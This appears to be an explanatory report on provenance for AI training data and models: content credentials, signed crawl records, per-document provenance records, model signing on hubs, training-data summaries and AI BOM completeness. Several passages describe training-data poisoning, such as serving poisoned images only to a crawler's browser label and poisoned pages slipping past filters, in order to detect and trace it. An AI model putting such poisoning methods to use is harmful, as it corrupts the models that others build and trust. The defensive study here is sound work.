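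Few files on the web have a C2PA credential. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, checks images on news sites every month. Its *Metawatch* found credentials on 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites on 1 November 2026, or about 40 images. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* gives details of the July run, which found 15. Four were on IPTC's own site, and OpenAI had signed six, so those six probably came from its image generator. Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, cites the image-analysis site FotoForensics, which finds about 600 signed images among the 900,000 it processes each year, nearly all of them AI-generated. A credential is therefore currently better evidence that an image is AI-generated than that it is a photograph.

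Some broadcasters routinely sign content. France Télévisions, for example, has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to IPTC. But these bulletins are videos on a special page of its website, so a crawler that collects text would miss them.

Credentials can also be lost before an image reaches the reader. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, and concludes that a missing credential is no evidence either way. IPTC's *About Metawatch* explains that content delivery networks, which store copies of a site's files close to its visitors, often strip image metadata automatically. Sometimes the credential remains but doesn't match the image. One of the 15 images in July failed for this reason, and IPTC names re-encoding by a delivery network as the typical cause. Cloudflare,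 which runs one of the largest such networks, added support for credentials in February 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025).

A training pipeline does similar damage. If a team resizes its images before storing them, the hashes in the credentials no longer match. The example corpus loses all its image credentials, because the cleaning programs keep only the words and discard the images. A signature over the page itself would not verify against the extracted text either, since that text is a different sequence of bytes.

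A team that wants to use credentials should therefore check them when the file arrives and save the result with the original file. A later check can give a different result. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe an image from Arizona's election office in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They also found that some validators accept signatures from keys that the issuer has withdrawn. With Google's Pixel 10 Pro, they could change a photograph's recorded location without breaking the signature, because the format lets a camera leave some bytes unprotected. A valid credential also doesn't show that the content is true, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out.

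### Signing what the crawler received

Since neither the connection nor the publisher provides usable evidence, the team has to fall back on a statement by whoever ran the crawler. Such a statement could look like this:

```
address:   https://example.org/recipes/soup
fetched:   2026-02-11T14:07:32Z
response:  sha256 7e02...
crawler:   example-crawler 4.2
operator:  crawl.example.com
```

Web archivists already have most of what this requires. They store each response in WARC, a format with fields for the address, the time and a hash. A newer format, WACZ, packs WARC files and an index into a single ZIP file, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. Each WACZ file contains a manifest with the hashes of the file's contents, as Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* explains, so one signature can cover many pages.

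Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification* describes two ways to sign. An anonymous signature contains only a public key, which readers have to get separately from the archive's creator. The stronger kind uses the certificate of the creator's web domain and adds a timestamp from an independent service. The sample output in *A library for signing and timestamping file hashes*, the page for one such tool, shows the observer's domain, the time and the version of the signing software. The team should also record the crawler's version, because a new version may follow different links or handle errors differently.

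A Webrecorder developer who posts as ikreymer acknowledges that the signature can prove only that a particular observer created the archive, because TLS can't prove what a site sent. The observer could invent a page, sign it and get a valid timestamp. Users therefore have to decide whether to trust the observer, just as they do with the platform that signs a build record.

An attacker can also deceive an honest operator. Carlini and colleagues note that users trust every website to return the same content for an address to everyone, though nothing enforces this. About 77% of the requests in their logs had the same browser label, which img2dataset sends by default and which falsely identifies it as Firefox 72, a version from January 2020. A domain owner could send poisoned images to visitors with that label and harmless ones to everyone else. A person who checked the address in an ordinary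 browser would see nothing wrong.

To catch this, the team could fetch a sample of pages again from another network, with a different label, and compare the extracted text. Pages that differ only in their advertisements would match. Somebody would still have to check the mismatches, because a news site might have updated a story between the visits. The comparison would also miss poison that is served to every visitor, as with the 250 pages described earlier, because both crawlers would fetch and sign the same text.

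The records are more useful once someone suspects an attack. When Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks, they searched for domains that had changed both owner and content. A team that has recorded addresses and fetch times could run a similar search on its own crawl and list every page it fetched shortly after a domain changed hands. If a domain belonged to an attacker, the team could find everything it had fetched from that domain.

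### A 100-byte record for each document

For this to work, each document's record has to follow it through the pipeline. The layout below fits into 100 bytes.

| Content | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Hash of the page as received | 32 |
| Hash of the cleaned text | 32 |
| Fetch time | 8 |
| Position of the original page in the archive | 12 |
| Number of the address in a separate list | 8 |
| Crawler version | 2 |
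| Version of the filter settings | 2 |
| Score from the quality classifier | 4 |

For 500 million documents, the records take up 50 GB, or 5% of the size of the corpus. The list of addresses would add another 40 GB before compression, assuming an average of 80 characters per address. Signatures need almost no space, because the team can sign one root hash for all the records instead of signing each one.

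The original pages cost the most to store. If they average 50 kB, 500 million of them take up 25 TB, compared with 1 TB for the finished corpus. Without the pages, the first hash in each record is of little use, since nobody can repeat the extraction or see what the page looked like. A team that can't afford to keep every page indefinitely could keep them all for a year, or keep a random sample.

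Extraction and filtering remove information that the surviving records can't restore. The extraction program drops the page's layout, links and hidden text, any of which might show that a page was spam or part of a coordinated campaign. Pipelines usually delete documents that fail a filter, along with their records. If an attacker submitted 10,000 poisoned pages and the filter caught 9,750, the rejected pages would be the best evidence for finding the 250 that got through. Keeping the 100-byte record of every rejected page, with the rule that rejected it, would preserve some of that evidence.

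Deduplication causes a different problem by discarding source addresses. Suppose the same text appears on 40 sites. The program keeps one copy and records one address for it. If one of the other 39 sites was the original source and later turns out to be malicious, a search for its address will find nothing, even though its text is in the corpus. The team also loses the count of sites, which it would need to apply Carlini and colleagues' idea of trusting only widely published content.

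The team can prevent this by keeping a list of the copies it removed. Each entry needs two eight-byte numbers, one for the removed page's address and one for the document kept in its place, so a list of a billion copies would take up 16 GB. Entries for near-duplicates also need a hash of the removed text, because the removed and kept copies may differ in the sentence that an attacker added. Some pipelines also delete repeated paragraphs inside documents. The remaining text then matches no page on the web, and tracing it to its source requires the original page and the exact version of the program that deleted the paragraphs.

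## How far has industry adopted them?

A team could apply most of these methods to the example corpus today with free software, but companies have mostly applied them to finished models. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes, and anyone can check the signatures. Leading developers mostly describe their training data in short written summaries that outsiders can't check.

A claim that industry has "adopted" a method can refer to any of four stages:

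1. Somebody has published a standard.
2. A working tool produces or checks the records.
3. A company uses the method on its own models or data.
4. Outsiders can check the records themselves.

### Signatures on model hubs

Model hubs are websites where developers share models and often datasets. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing in NGC, the company's catalogue of AI software. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes there in the OMS format, and it claims to be the first major hub to do so. The company promotes signing as part of a product it sells, but anyone can check a signature by downloading it with the model and running the open-source tool. For models, NGC has therefore reached the fourth stage.

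NVIDIA's adoption of the model-signing tool is weaker evidence of wider demand, because NVIDIA helped build it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) lists project leaders from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company.

An NGC signature identifies NVIDIA, which isn't always the model's developer. For example, the signature on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published the files, but provides no assurance from Meta. NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace both. Users could guard against this by checking the certificate against a separate source.

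Users also have to choose to check signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but users verify the signature in a separate step. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) likewise finds that enforcement is still manual when servers download models. An add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for running programs on clusters of machines, can check a signature before a job starts, but only if someone has labelled the job for checking. Red Hat ships the add-on in one of its products.

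Google's Kaggle, where people share models and datasets, is less advanced. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with a prototype, although its introduction says that Kaggle has integrated OMS. In the prototype, a developer uploads a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it through Sigstore under the developer's Kaggle identity. Kaggle then checks the signature and shows the result on the model's page, and users can repeat the check. According to OpenSSF, which promotes the format, this put Kaggle at the second stage in July 2025.

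Hugging Face has long let developers sign commits (saved changes to a repository) with keys they manage themselves, but hardly anyone does. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 1,240 signed commits among 2.02 million in 2023, and only 296 of those signed commits passed Hugging Face's own check. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish developers' keys and declined to share them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the status the site displays. Chaudhuri and colleagues, engineers at Google, blame the low use on the work of managing keys.

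In June 2026, Hugging Face began letting automated jobs publish under their workflow identity, without a stored password-like token, according to its *Changelog*. This makes it harder for attackers to steal credentials for uploading poisoned files, but it doesn't give people who download files a signature to check.

The same study compared Hugging Face with three software registries.

| Registry | Artifacts signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those |
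|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central is the only one of the four registries that requires signatures. Docker Hub's signatures were all valid because its tool automates most of the signing process and won't upload an invalid signature. On Maven Central and PyPI, over 99% of failures involved the public key, which had typically expired or gone missing. It appears that requiring signatures increases their number and automating the process keeps them valid, so a hub would need to do both to get many valid signatures.

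### Google's internal records

In April 2024, Google said it was starting to sign provenance for its own models. Each signed record ties a model to the service account (a non-human login) that trained it. The aim is to stop an insider from overwriting a model unnoticed.

Google had a catalogue of datasets, which outsiders couldn't see. Each version of a dataset had a unique identifier and an entry listing its owner, location, contents and SHA-256 hash. Google's data-loading programs could use these identifiers, so the company could trace a training job back to the exact version it used. This was the third stage, but without signatures on the datasets, which Google was still only investigating.

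### Is there a signed public dataset?

In their accounts of hub signing, NVIDIA, OpenSSF and Hugging Face don't mention any large public training dataset with a signature or a build attestation. One may exist elsewhere, since anyone can run the signing tool on a folder of data. NVIDIA says in a security guide that model signing also covers supporting "datasets", but this could mean only files packaged with a model, so it doesn't show that the company signs training corpora.

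The nearest public equivalent is the list of image hashes that comes with LAION-400M and some similar datasets. Outsiders can check an image against its hash, but the list is unsigned, so they have to trust the place where they got it.

The table places the main efforts on the four-stage scale.

| Effort | Covers | Stage reached | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signatures on NGC | Models | 4 | 2025 |
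| Signed commits on Hugging Face | Models | 4 in part, since the keys are secret | 2023 |
| Google's signed provenance | Models | 3, in progress | April 2024 |
| OMS on Kaggle | Models | 2, as a prototype | July 2025 |
| Image hashes for LAION-400M and others | Datasets | 4, but without signatures | 2024 |
| Google's catalogue with hashes | Datasets | 3 | April 2024 |
| SPDX dataset entries | Datasets | 2, with a trial at one company | 2025 |
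| OMS for datasets | Datasets | Planned | July 2026 |

Apache Sourcelume, still in development, is between the first and second stages, and the G7's list of minimum elements is at the first.

### What leading developers disclose in 2026

Most of what leading developers now publish about their data is a response to legal pressure. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for it. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. Enforcement began on 2 August, and AIAL, an Irish research group that tracks the summaries, had found 39 by 7 August and 80 by early December. California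 also requires high-level summaries. xAI asked an appeals court in November to block enforcement against it, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
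|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

A group that wants stricter compliance assigned these grades, but the omissions it lists are specific. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers say they used Common Crawl, a large public web crawl, without saying which version. Common Crawl periodically publishes new versions, so readers can't tell which pages a model was trained on. The template also calls for the domains a developer crawled, but in August no developer had named specific websites. Some companies say only that they "may" filter illegal content.

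AIAL also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't have one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls this list preliminary, and a summary for one model can sometimes cover models derived from it.

Even a summary with every domain and version filled in would only describe the dataset, not prove what was in it. It would show a website's owner where to look, but a developer could leave out a source and no one could tell from the document. Orr argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that these laws also leave hidden the practices and reasoning that shape a dataset.

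### How complete are AI BOMs?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) had to generate the AI BOMs for the largest study of them, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They started from 2.9 million public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They generated the BOMs with a tool that reads a model's page and files, made by OWASP, the organisation behind CycloneDX. To measure completeness, they used the tool's own score, out of 100, for how many fields it had filled.

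The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. The scores make the BOMs look better than they are, because 20 points are for basic fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which every BOM included.

| Field | Share of BOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Model's name | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
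| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Use of sensitive personal information | 0% |

Nearly all the BOMs had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. A buyer who checked only that the field wasn't empty would miss the placeholders. The study didn't test whether the information was true, and the fields it counted didn't include a hash of the training data.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. Seven fields on model cards, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 BOMs. At least some developers had very likely written about intended use, and Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. They also cite ALOHA, a similar tool whose developers tested it on 312 models and reported problems with incomplete and inconsistent model cards.

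Most models don't declare their training data, though popular ones apparently do so more often. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of all models on Hugging Face declare it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited models with at least one "like" and the models they derive from. They could link about 26% to a dataset, including datasets declared only by a parent model. Among the more frequently downloaded models in the BOM study, 39% named a dataset.

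A dataset's name also may not be enough to identify it. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from the model pages and could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on Hugging Face, leaving nearly one in five unmatched. Many names were incomplete, for example because the developer had left out the organisation that published the dataset. If a model's page said only "corpus", nobody could tell which dataset of that name it meant.

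Dataset pages have similar gaps. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined metadata for 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face. All had identifiers, creation dates and download counts, but only 12.9% stated their intended task and only 10.2% stated their language.

### Licences after the 2024 audit

The 2024 audit found licence information missing in more than 70% of cases, a figure that is now a historical baseline. Jewitt and colleagues studied a later stage of the problem, where datasets have a licence label but lack the documents behind it. They traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, using model data from August 2025, then checked the datasets, models and applications in the 28,724 chains where all three had a permissive licence label (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences allow almost any use, but anyone who redistributes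 the work must include the licence text and copyright notice.

| | Number checked | Include licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 74.2% |

Among the datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, which leaves it legally unclear what the owner has allowed. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 70%, because the two audits measured different things, and a dataset can have a correct label without the text. Even when datasets included both the licence text and the notice, only 27.6% of the models trained on them kept the notice.

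A BOM generator that copies the label would record a permissive licence for all these datasets, and the entry would look complete. The label may also be wrong, since the uploader chooses it, and earlier researchers found datasets labelled more permissively than their creators intended. Rajbahadur, one of the auditors, also led the paper on SPDX's dataset fields, so he has a professional interest in better licence records. The team has published its data and software for others to check.

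### Why companies hold back

A precise record of training data can help someone sue the company that wrote it. Jewitt and colleagues note that US courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and that two cases from 2025, against Meta and Ross Intelligence, had different outcomes, so a developer can't be sure that naming a dataset is safe. Signing the record increases the risk, because the developer can't easily dispute it later. AIAL found in August that no summary mentioned a data source involved in a lawsuit over AI training at the time.

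Publishing detailed provenance records would also show competitors a company's filter rules and mixture weights. A company could still keep these records privately, signing everything internally and showing them only to an auditor.

The extra computation is probably a minor obstacle. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a research prototype that writes a signed BOM, with dataset hashes, while a model trains. Writing the BOM took nearly the same time however long training lasted. The developers tested it on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, so the result may not hold for a cluster with thousands of processors.

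Changing how people work takes more effort. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that provenance is hard to add to an existing training workflow. They also find SLSA's higher build levels hard to reach for models, because training takes a long time, uses many resources and is difficult to isolate. They advise starting with unique identifiers and fixed versions for every dataset. For ordinary software, Google made its build service sign everything by default, so each team didn't have to change how it worked. A data team can't do the same if its engineers run cleaning scripts on whatever machine is free, because it has no central service to change.

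According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for security flaws and automation. A data vendor with both kinds of customer may have to do extra work to supply both competing formats. OMS does not yet support datasets, but support is planned.

The vendor also pays for all this work, but its customers get most of the benefit, and only if they verify the data. NVIDIA's post on signing gives no figure for how many do. The older image datasets described earlier came with hashes, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. Unless buyers ask for a signed manifest or reject data without one, a vendor has little commercial reason to produce it.

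### A slow start, or a different problem?

One explanation is that datasets are following the same slow path as software, where adoption of signing is still low after many years. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion commits to software projects, and cautions that signers tend to be security-conscious or prominent developers.

Most of these signatures may not reflect a decision by the developer. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that a third of 869,437 commits had correct signatures. But GitHub automatically signs changes that people make on its website. Excluding those changes and commits by bots lowered the share to 9.65%, so about 87% of the correct signatures were on the excluded commits. If hubs signed datasets on upload, as Kaggle's prototype does for models, adoption could rise quickly without developers changing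 their habits.

Work on compressed models also suggests that some missing records could be produced, but nobody writes them down. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a format for compressed models that people run on their own computers. They asked whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. After a decade of work, this kind of reproduction is possible for over 96% of packages in Debian, a version of Linux. None of the 198 repositories recorded the compiler settings and other details of the machine that did the compression, and GGUF has no field for them.

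When the researchers worked out the missing details for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. Many of the highest-scoring models in the BOM study were also in GGUF format, so a model can have one of the most complete BOMs and still lack the information needed to verify the model.

The other explanation is that data differ in kind from software. Software companies sign programs so that customers can check that they downloaded the right file. Leading AI developers usually keep their training data private, so customers have no copy to check against a signature. Naming an open-source library in a software BOM is usually harmless because the library's licence permits its use, while naming a web crawl can reveal that the developer used copyrighted material without a licence. Crawled pages also have no publisher's signature for developers to build on.

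Each explanation seems right for a different group of datasets. Public datasets on hubs resemble software packages because strangers download them, a hub controls the upload, and the signing tool already works on their files. Requiring signatures could therefore make signing more common, as it did on Maven Central. That requirement would not affect a private corpus that its owner never uploads. Customers or regulators would have to ask for evidence about the finished model instead, and the methods that could provide it without revealing the data are still in development.
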